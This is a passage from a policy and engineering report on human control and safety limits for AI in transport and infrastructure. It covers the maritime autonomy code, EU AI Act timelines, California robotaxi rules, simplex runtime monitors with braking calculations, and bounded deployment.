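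People often apply the term to the 2018 crash in Tempe. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the woman in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

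The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash, so Vasquez had more control than a scapegoat would have had. But Uber had given one person the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier. Vasquez could be at fault and still have taken blame that belonged to the company.

### Meaningful human control

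Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have meaningful control over an autonomous system if it meets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for it.

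A car with no driver may meet these conditions. If a robotaxi reliably stops for children because its designers wanted it to, and those designers understand its limits, it is under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching. A person with a hand on a switch may still fail the conditions. This gives them an advantage over rules that only require a human in the loop, because those rules would count a bored supervisor as control.

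One objection to the tracking condition is that people's reasons conflict, and the condition doesn't by itself determine whose should take priority. The residents near the junction want a quiet street, the app's users want a quick trip, and the ambulance crew wants a clear road. The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet, because a designer who understood the software last year may satisfy it without being able to stop a car today.

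### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

Shipping now has international rules that try to specify who is responsible. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers ships with functions that software performs or people operate remotely. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency plans to start work in December on a framework for gathering experience with the code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

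The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains. A passenger ferry such as the *Olympia Dream Seto* is therefore outside it. Each ship that it covers should have a human master, or captain, who is responsible for safe operation at all times, whatever the software is doing. Four groups of rules are meant to make this possible:

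- **Place:** The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is.
- **Transfer:** Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one holds command at a time. A new master needs enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over. The ship and the centre should both show where control lies, and two places should never be able to exercise it at once.
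- **Override:** The means of overriding the navigation software should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system they control. A stop button that sends a request to the navigation software is useless if that software has frozen.
- **Records:** The operator should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both remote commands and the software's own decisions.

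Thirty days of data is enough to investigate a collision, which people notice immediately, but may not be enough for a fault that shows up slowly. Waymo detected its first known school-bus case 33 days after it began releasing the faulty software, so a fleet that kept only 30 days of data would already have lost its records of the first days.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, objects that the code's idea of autonomy is unclear. The late draft she worked from defines autonomous equipment as working without human intervention, but then requires human oversight and control. She doubts that any function can be completely autonomous if a person always has to supervise it. She also finds it unclear whether a remote centre could itself run without people.

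The adopted wording resolves part of this. Equipment is autonomous if it can determine its actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", so a system that needs no help in good weather can still have a captain able to step in. But under the code, the crew or remote operators should also always be able and prepared to take over without risk to the task. This is difficult in practice, because an owner who keeps them that ready saves little labour, and people who mostly watch ships that need no help may lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned.

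### The likelier danger

In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz argues that the likelier problem is a capability gap, in which the master answers for the ship but lacks part of what control requires. "Responsibility gap" is a less precise description of the danger, because the code makes it fairly easy to identify a responsible person, the certified master.

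He argues that a master's power to command now depends on sensors that other people chose, software that a supplier wrote, a radio link that may weaken, and a company's division of tasks, and no longer comes from standing on the bridge. Any of these can fail while the master remains formally in charge. He therefore asks for intelligible information, enough time to use it, clear lines of authority, and records that show afterwards whether the master could realistically have intervened.

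He ties this to the law of the sea, which requires each country to exercise effective control over ships registered under its flag and to require their masters to help people in distress. A captain ashore may know about a sinking boat and order the ship toward it, but if nobody is aboard and the rescue equipment needs a crew, the ship can't get anyone out of the water. The code calls for equipment that people can use without a crew but leaves the design to the owner.

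Neves da Luz also separates operational responsibility from liability, which the code does not settle. His article interprets the rules and gives no evidence of how often masters ashore lack what they need. He wants this studied during the trial period, using near misses and failed attempts to override the software as well as completed voyages.

### One master, three ships

Suppose a captain ashore is responsible for three crewless cargo ships. Ship A is in open water and needs no attention. At 02:00, the link to ship B deteriorates while the ship is near some fishing boats. The camera pictures stop, and the radar image arrives 40 seconds late. A ship at 12 knots travels about 250 metres in that time. The captain needs six minutes to work out a safe course.

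At 02:01 ship C enters fog and has to slow down by 02:04. Until an update last night, its software slowed the ship in fog automatically. Now it sounds an alert and leaves the speed to the captain. The captain glances at the alert, assumes the ship is already slowing, and goes back to ship B until 02:06.

| Part of control | Ship B, with the degraded link | Ship C, with the new software |
|---|---|---|
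| Information | Late, and without pictures | Complete |
| Understanding | Good | Out of date |
| Time | Six minutes of work | Three minutes to act |
| Authority | Full | Full |
| Means | Commands may arrive late | The override works |

The captain has full authority over both ships and a working override on ship C, but still loses control of ship C for two minutes. A captain with only that ship to watch would probably have noticed its speed.

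IMO has rules relevant to each part of the problem. Operators should review their plan of operations after a software change, and some updates require a new survey. Ship B should enter a fallback state if its link becomes too poor, and the centre should be able to transfer one ship's alerts to another workstation. But transferring alerts does not transfer command, and a second captain who needed ten minutes to become familiar with ship C could not properly take over in three minutes.

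The most useful protection would therefore have to come earlier. The code allows each ship only one master, or captain, at a time, but does not expressly forbid one person from being master of several ships. It suggests that authorities may need to review a centre's approval when the centre adds a second ship. Authorities could also require the company to brief every captain before an update changes who does what, and to give each captain fewer ships on the first nights afterwards.

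If ship C hit another vessel, the captain would be the obvious person to blame, because the records would show that he saw and ignored an alert. The same records could help his defence by showing the trouble on ship B and when, if ever, the company told him about the update. The company and the software supplier would have to explain the update. Under the usual collision rules, the shipowners would share the cost of the damage according to fault, whatever happened to the captain.

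### How the EU's AI Act treats transport

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Their providers must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to a legal duty to prevent a capability gap.

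None of these duties applies yet. A recent amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for road-traffic management, hiring and credit as 2 December 2027. AI built into certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that check compliance.

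Even then, the Act may not cover most smart traffic signals. Under the amending law, software has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. A program that divides up green time to shorten queues would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, at least where a separate monitor makes its failures harmless. The monitor has a safety function but usually contains no AI.

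The EU regulates high-risk AI in vehicles, marine equipment and railways mostly through each sector's own laws. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in these products. The Act's full title, as cited by the Council of the EU, names vehicle, marine and rail laws that it amends. The amendments require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules for each sector.

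This arrangement sensibly avoids a second approval of the same equipment, which could produce conflicting demands. Sector authorities already approve brakes, signalling and, under UN Regulation 156, the way carmakers manage updates. But protection then depends on when each sector's rules are updated. Machinery has just moved to the same list, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law, with a target date of August 2028.

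If the junction described in the opening were in the EU, the car would come under vehicle law, while the signal software and the navigation app would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. No provider would have to assess what the three do together, because nobody sells them as one system.

### Liability for updates

New EU product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a manufacturer must pay for certain harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. The rules expressly treat software as a product. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

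The new rules on updates are the biggest change for the machines in this report. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Under the new rules, this defence fails if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If an August update made a safe car dangerous, the carmaker could not escape liability by showing that the car was safe in July. If an update changes a product substantially, the changed product counts as newly placed on the market. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the older one defective.

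Injured people often can't prove what went wrong inside a complex system. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules help when the system uses a learned model that even its maker finds hard to explain.

The rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but only people, not companies, can claim. A railway whose trains will not start would have to rely on its contract. A patient harmed by a late ambulance would still have to identify a defective product, which could be difficult if every machine at the junction worked as intended.

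### California's rules for driverless fleets

California has gone further than the EU in specifying what fleet operators must do within minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that the department adopted on 28 April and is phasing in. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote assistants.

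The 30-second rule addresses the jammed hotline during the San Francisco blackout. The two-minute rule is weaker than it sounds, because it only requires the company to send the instruction within that time. A car that is waiting for an assistant's answer or is stuck behind another robotaxi may not be able to obey.

Since 1 July, California police who see a driverless car commit a traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to pass the police notice to the department, or 24 if the officer thought the driving endangered others. The department then investigates, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot correct the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). Because the notice goes to the company, a remote assistant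 who gave the car a wrong answer is less likely to take the blame.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires permit applicants to provide a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the cars are safe. Makers of ordinary-sized cars must also drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison, so the assurance has to come mainly from the safety case.

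Some later changes require an amended permit, with an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles, about as many as Waymo's whole fleet drives in an hour. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require an amendment, from the level of automation to the days of operation. A release that only changes how cars predict other road users, like the one behind the school-bus fault, might not be among them.

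CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles to get November's freeway ban lifted. Waymo has the data and bears the burden of proof, but the DMV still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. It may bring in outside experts to review a safety case. Covington notes that the rules let the DMV revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk" but don't define the term, and that a separate state commission has its own requirements for robotaxi companies.

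## Engineering limits on what the AI may do

A regulator that can't predict how a driverless car's software will behave may still be able to assess a limit on what the software is allowed to do. This is the main reply to the five premises. If simpler, well-tested equipment can overrule an AI in time, nobody has to understand the AI completely. In a lift, for example, a mechanism keeps the doors shut between floors, so a bad program for choosing floors wastes people's time but shouldn't let anyone fall down the shaft.

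An AI has bounded authority if it can choose only actions that such equipment permits. The reply is strong for trains, weaker for cars on a crowded street, and very weak for a news feed.

### The simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, the simplex architecture, in 2001. It combines a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a learned model, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A monitor decides which of them is in charge, by repeating these steps many times a second:

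1. The capable controller proposes an action, such as keeping the present speed.
2. The monitor measures the machine's position and speed, and predicts where the action would lead before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from there, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the monitor gives control to the simple controller immediately, while recovery is still possible.
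5. The capable controller gets control back once the danger has passed or, in some designs, once a person has reset the system.

The monitor has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet, though no controller can prevent the crash.

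*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so one that can only brake may be enough.

The design also answers much of the third premise, about change after approval. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers don't have to verify the safety equipment again when the capable controller changes. A carmaker could retrain its driving model every week and keep the same proof, as long as the retraining didn't change the brakes, the monitor or the monitor's sensors.

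### A braking example

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake. The brakes take hold t seconds after the monitor switches, and then slow the car by a metres per second every second. From a speed of v, the car needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

At 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a delay of half a second and dry-road braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes take hold and another 25 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is at least 35 metres away, plus the distance the car covers between two checks.

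If the monitor switches half a second late, the obstacle is 25 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow, brakes over the remaining 15, and hits the obstacle at 28 mph. The simple controller works perfectly, but it takes over when the car can no longer stop in time.

A monitor can also switch on time for the wrong road. The table assumes that wet-road braking is half as strong.

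| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road | Stopping distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 11 m | 18 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 35 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 71 m | 128 m |

If engineers set the monitor for a dry road and it switches at 35 metres on a wet one, the car hits the obstacle at 32 mph. They could set it for a wet road at all times, but then the car would brake needlessly on dry days.

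*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that a safety case has to examine what the two controllers share, including sensors, power supplies and processors. If the AI and the monitor rely on the same sensor and it gets dirty, both may miss an obstacle.

### Evidence from aircraft, robots and simulated cars

The best evidence comes from American fighter aircraft, where a system called Auto GCAS takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a tight turn in May 2016, after which his F-16 went into a steep dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014, while *Safety, Trust, and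 Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) counts 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the unverified controller it monitors is the pilot. Its record therefore shows that a simple monitor can save an aircraft from an unpredictable controller, but not that it can do so when the controller is a learned one. Monitoring is also much easier in this case because the ground doesn't move.

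The system's designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore tested how late pilots would pull up, and counted a rescue as acceptable if it began within the last 1.5 seconds before a collision became unavoidable.

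Needless intervention is also the main drawback of safety layers in cars. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test a safety layer that detects obstacles by laser with a simple geometric method. They placed an obstacle in the car's lane and made the driving software miss it. The car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and never crashed with it.

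An earlier version of the safety layer often braked for obstacles in the next lane, even though the car could have driven past them, and the car completed only one run in ten. It completed seven in ten when the layer could use the lane markings the AI detected to tell which obstacles mattered. These figures somewhat overstate how much the unnecessary braking would disrupt driving, because each run ended as soon as the car came to a full stop, whereas a real car could have driven on.

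Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified AI. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer can use lane markings without losing its safety guarantee if lane detection works independently of obstacle detection. But in their test, the same driving model detected both using the same sensors, so a single fault might affect both.

Besides switching between controllers, engineers can apply a limit with a safety filter, which changes each action as little as necessary, or a blended design, which moves control gradually from one controller to the other. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) favors switching, because filters can make the controls jitter near the limit and blended commands can cancel each other out. Its monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision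 on average and kept a small mobile robot safe while a learned controller steered it. The paper also explains that monitors switch too early because engineers can usually prove recovery for only some of the states from which it is possible, and the monitor has to treat the rest as dangerous.

### Comparison with railways and traffic signals

A railway interlocking blocks unsafe routes before any signal clears. It works more like a filter than a switch between controllers, because the dispatching software keeps control of routing and can request another route. A blocked request therefore causes little disruption.

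A traffic signal uses both methods. Its controller blocks any request for conflicting greens before the lamps change. If a wiring fault or software error produces conflicting greens anyway, a separate conflict monitor switches the junction to flashing red, which serves as the simple controller, within about half a second. The monitor acts only after the conflicting greens appear. That delay would be too long for the braking car, but it is usually short enough at a junction because drivers take more than half a second to move off.

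Both devices are easier to check than a car's monitor because they work from a short list. A junction with eight streams of traffic has 28 pairs of streams, and an engineer can mark each pair as compatible or not. A car's monitor has to calculate what is safe because nobody can list every combination of speed, distance and road surface.

Automatic train protection also relies on calculation, and it is the closest railway equivalent of the simplex architecture. It uses the location of the end of the clear track and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop before that point. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop.

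### When every machine stays within its limits

The machines at the junction with the burst water main all stayed within sensible limits. The driverless car stopped, as a simplex monitor would have made it do, and blocked an ambulance. Limits on each machine therefore answer the first premise, about joint behaviour, only for harms that each machine can prevent by itself. These include collisions but not traffic jams. One event can also put a whole fleet into its fallback state, as the San Francisco blackout nearly did.

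A company could apply the simplex idea to its whole fleet. In the earlier example, the queue of requests for help could no longer clear by itself once it reached about 400. A rule that started withdrawing cars at 200 requests would act after about six minutes, about four minutes before the queue reached 400. Waymo's new alert about dark traffic signals is a step in this direction, but it warns staff and leaves the decision to them.

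### Other measures and their costs

Several older measures address premises that a monitor leaves mostly unanswered.

| Measure | Premise it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different software on parallel systems | Shared faults | Developing and maintaining each version |
| Local override | Difficulty of stopping | Training, and a risk of misuse |
| Manual drills | Weak supervision, difficulty of replacing the system | Staff time and slower service |
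| Spare supervisory capacity | Weak supervision | Wages for people who usually have little to do |
| Logs | Joint behaviour, change after approval | Staff to read them |
| Limits on remote access | Shared faults, stopping by outsiders | Slower repairs |

Nuclear plants use differently designed programs for the same job. According to *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating high-risk operations, this is the established defence against faults present in every identical copy of a program, which are the main concern about common-cause failure in the plants' digital controls. Using different designs does help, but less than it appears to. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that different people had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent,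 apparently because people find the same problems hard.

Two different programs may also give conflicting outputs. A train can then simply stop, but a ship in a narrow channel needs a third program so that the system can follow the majority, which adds to the cost.

Local override works even when the network is down, but somebody has to visit every machine. Many American signal cabinets have a small panel that lets a police officer change the lights by hand, and Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015 by closing switches at the substations. If moving a stranded robotaxi takes ten minutes, one crew needs ten hours to move 60.

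Manual drills keep this kind of recovery possible and take little working time. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, from organisations such as Maersk whose staff still knew how to do the work manually. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) add in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that people's judgement also gets worse in a crisis because stress narrows their attention, so anyone who takes over from the AI needs practice under pressure.

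Keeping spare assistants on duty is cheaper than it may sound. In the queue example, 70 assistants faced 100 requests a minute and needed 30 more. Having 30 extra people on duty around the clock takes about 126 full-time employees. At $50,000 each, that is $6.3 million a year, or $2,100 per car in a fleet of 3,000. Calling people in from home would save most of this cost, but they might arrive after the backlog had become impossible to clear. The extra assistants would also need regular practice.

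Investigators can use logs to explain the systems' joint behaviour afterwards, but logs don't stop anything. If a signal controller records 100 bytes a second, 1,000 junctions produce about 3 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. It is harder to get the signal's owner, the app's owner and the car's operator to share their records and use the same clock. Waymo took weeks to trace its school-bus fault to an interaction between two features, but it owned both.

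Limits on remote access reduce the number of machines that one bad command can reach, but they also slow down good updates, as in the Oslo bus example. A compromise is to let the maker prepare an update and let the operator decide when to install it, using a staged rollout.

### What the security agencies advise

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners recommend many of these measures for AI in operational technology. Their guidance has four principles: understand AI's particular risks, consider whether AI suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies advise owners to first check whether an established technology would be enough, and to set performance thresholds below which the equipment returns to non-AI control.

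The agencies would rather have equipment send data out to an AI system than give the AI a permanent connection into the control network. They advise that logs show whether the AI, a person or another machine took each action, and that staff practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the feel of a vibrating machine. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

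The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. That isn't practical for traffic signals as fast as Beijing's. For those, the agencies' suggestion of safety thresholds that trigger human intervention is more realistic.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no evidence of how well its measures work. It is most useful as a list of terms for a purchase contract.

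### Bounded deployment

In a 2026 review from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, Thapa and colleagues propose "bounded deployment" as the default for high-risk or irreversible actions. They define it as deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections, and how far the consequences of a mistake can spread. The system gets only the permissions it needs, people approve certain actions, and operators can undo changes.

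On a railway, such limits might let a dispatching assistant read the positions of all trains but propose changes on only one line. It could not send commands to the interlocking or alter its own permissions, and the old timetable would remain available. If a tired dispatcher accepted a bad proposal, late trains might still spread the delay to other lines, but the assistant could not repeat the mistake across the network.

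The review focuses on large general-purpose models, so its proposal fits them better than it fits a small model that times one signal. The proposal is also more a goal than a finished design, since the review lists bounded architectures as a subject for future research.

One reason for the delay is a problem called the research-practice mismatch. Researchers often test safeguards offline, on models they can inspect and in conditions they control. Infrastructure operators have old equipment, suppliers' models they can't inspect, and services they can't interrupt for a test. A safeguard that requires frequent retraining or full access to the model may work in a laboratory but not in a control room.

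The reviewers therefore want tests to measure the whole time from the start of a problem to its containment. Suppose a detector raises an alarm after one second, but staff need four minutes to confirm it, three to get permission and two to isolate the equipment. Letting staff act without asking a manager would save three minutes, while doubling the detector's speed would save only half a second.

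This diagnosis comes from a literature review, and the reviewers caution that the number of sources on a problem doesn't show how common it is. But the diagnosis fits Waymo's slow response to the San Francisco blackout.

Sharma and Pursiainen propose varying the AI's limits by task. In a power grid, software could balance loads by itself within fixed safety limits, because people react too slowly to do it. A person would have to approve the steps for restoring power after a failure, and in a major crisis people would set the goals and limits. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it requires somebody to recognise when an ordinary failure has become a crisis.

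### Measuring fragility

We need to know where infrastructure uses AI before we can tell whether such limits are common. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop ways to measure that use. It separates how much an organisation uses AI, what could make that use fragile (such as dependence on one supplier or lost skills), and how well the organisation has prepared for failure.

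The separation is useful because a system that uses AI heavily isn't necessarily fragile. A port that runs every crane with AI but practises manual operation each month may be safer than one with a single AI scheduling tool that nobody can replace. The project takes its detailed evidence from energy and water and also analyses food and telecommunications, so its indicators may need changes before they suit transport. The project page has no results yet.

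### From a train to a news feed

A safe limit is easiest to set for a train, because it moves along one line and stopping is usually safe. On a crowded street, other people can suddenly make a safe state dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van five metres ahead. With the dry-road brakes in the earlier example, a car would be certain to stop in time only if it was travelling at 13 mph or less. Keeping to this limit beside every parked vehicle would make the car very safe, but would also slow it greatly.

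Engineers can allow higher speeds by assuming that pedestrians rarely step out without warning, but the safety guarantee then holds only if that assumption is true. Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that obstacles stand still. Their guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, so it suits motorways, but they leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

An employer can limit a hiring model's authority by letting it reorder applications for recruiters but not reject any. This works only if the recruiters read the whole list. A monitor that had to block each wrongful rejection would have to identify the good applicants itself, and an employer with such a monitor wouldn't need the model.

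The difficulty in applying the simplex architecture to a news feed is deciding when to switch controllers. Every platform could keep a chronological feed ready as the simple controller. But no sensor measures whether a feed is making one user more hostile or narrowing her interests, and researchers need thousands of people to detect a small change in opinion. The switch may also come too late, because the accounts people follow under the algorithm stay in their feeds afterwards, as happened on X.

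A platform can still limit what the feed shows, for instance by capping the share of posts on one topic or by moving hostile posts down, which Piccardi and colleagues did with measurable effect. But people disagree about which posts are hostile, and Piccardi's team used a language model to identify them. Nobody knows how to verify that judgement, unlike a braking distance, so the monitor would have the same weakness as the system it was supposed to limit.
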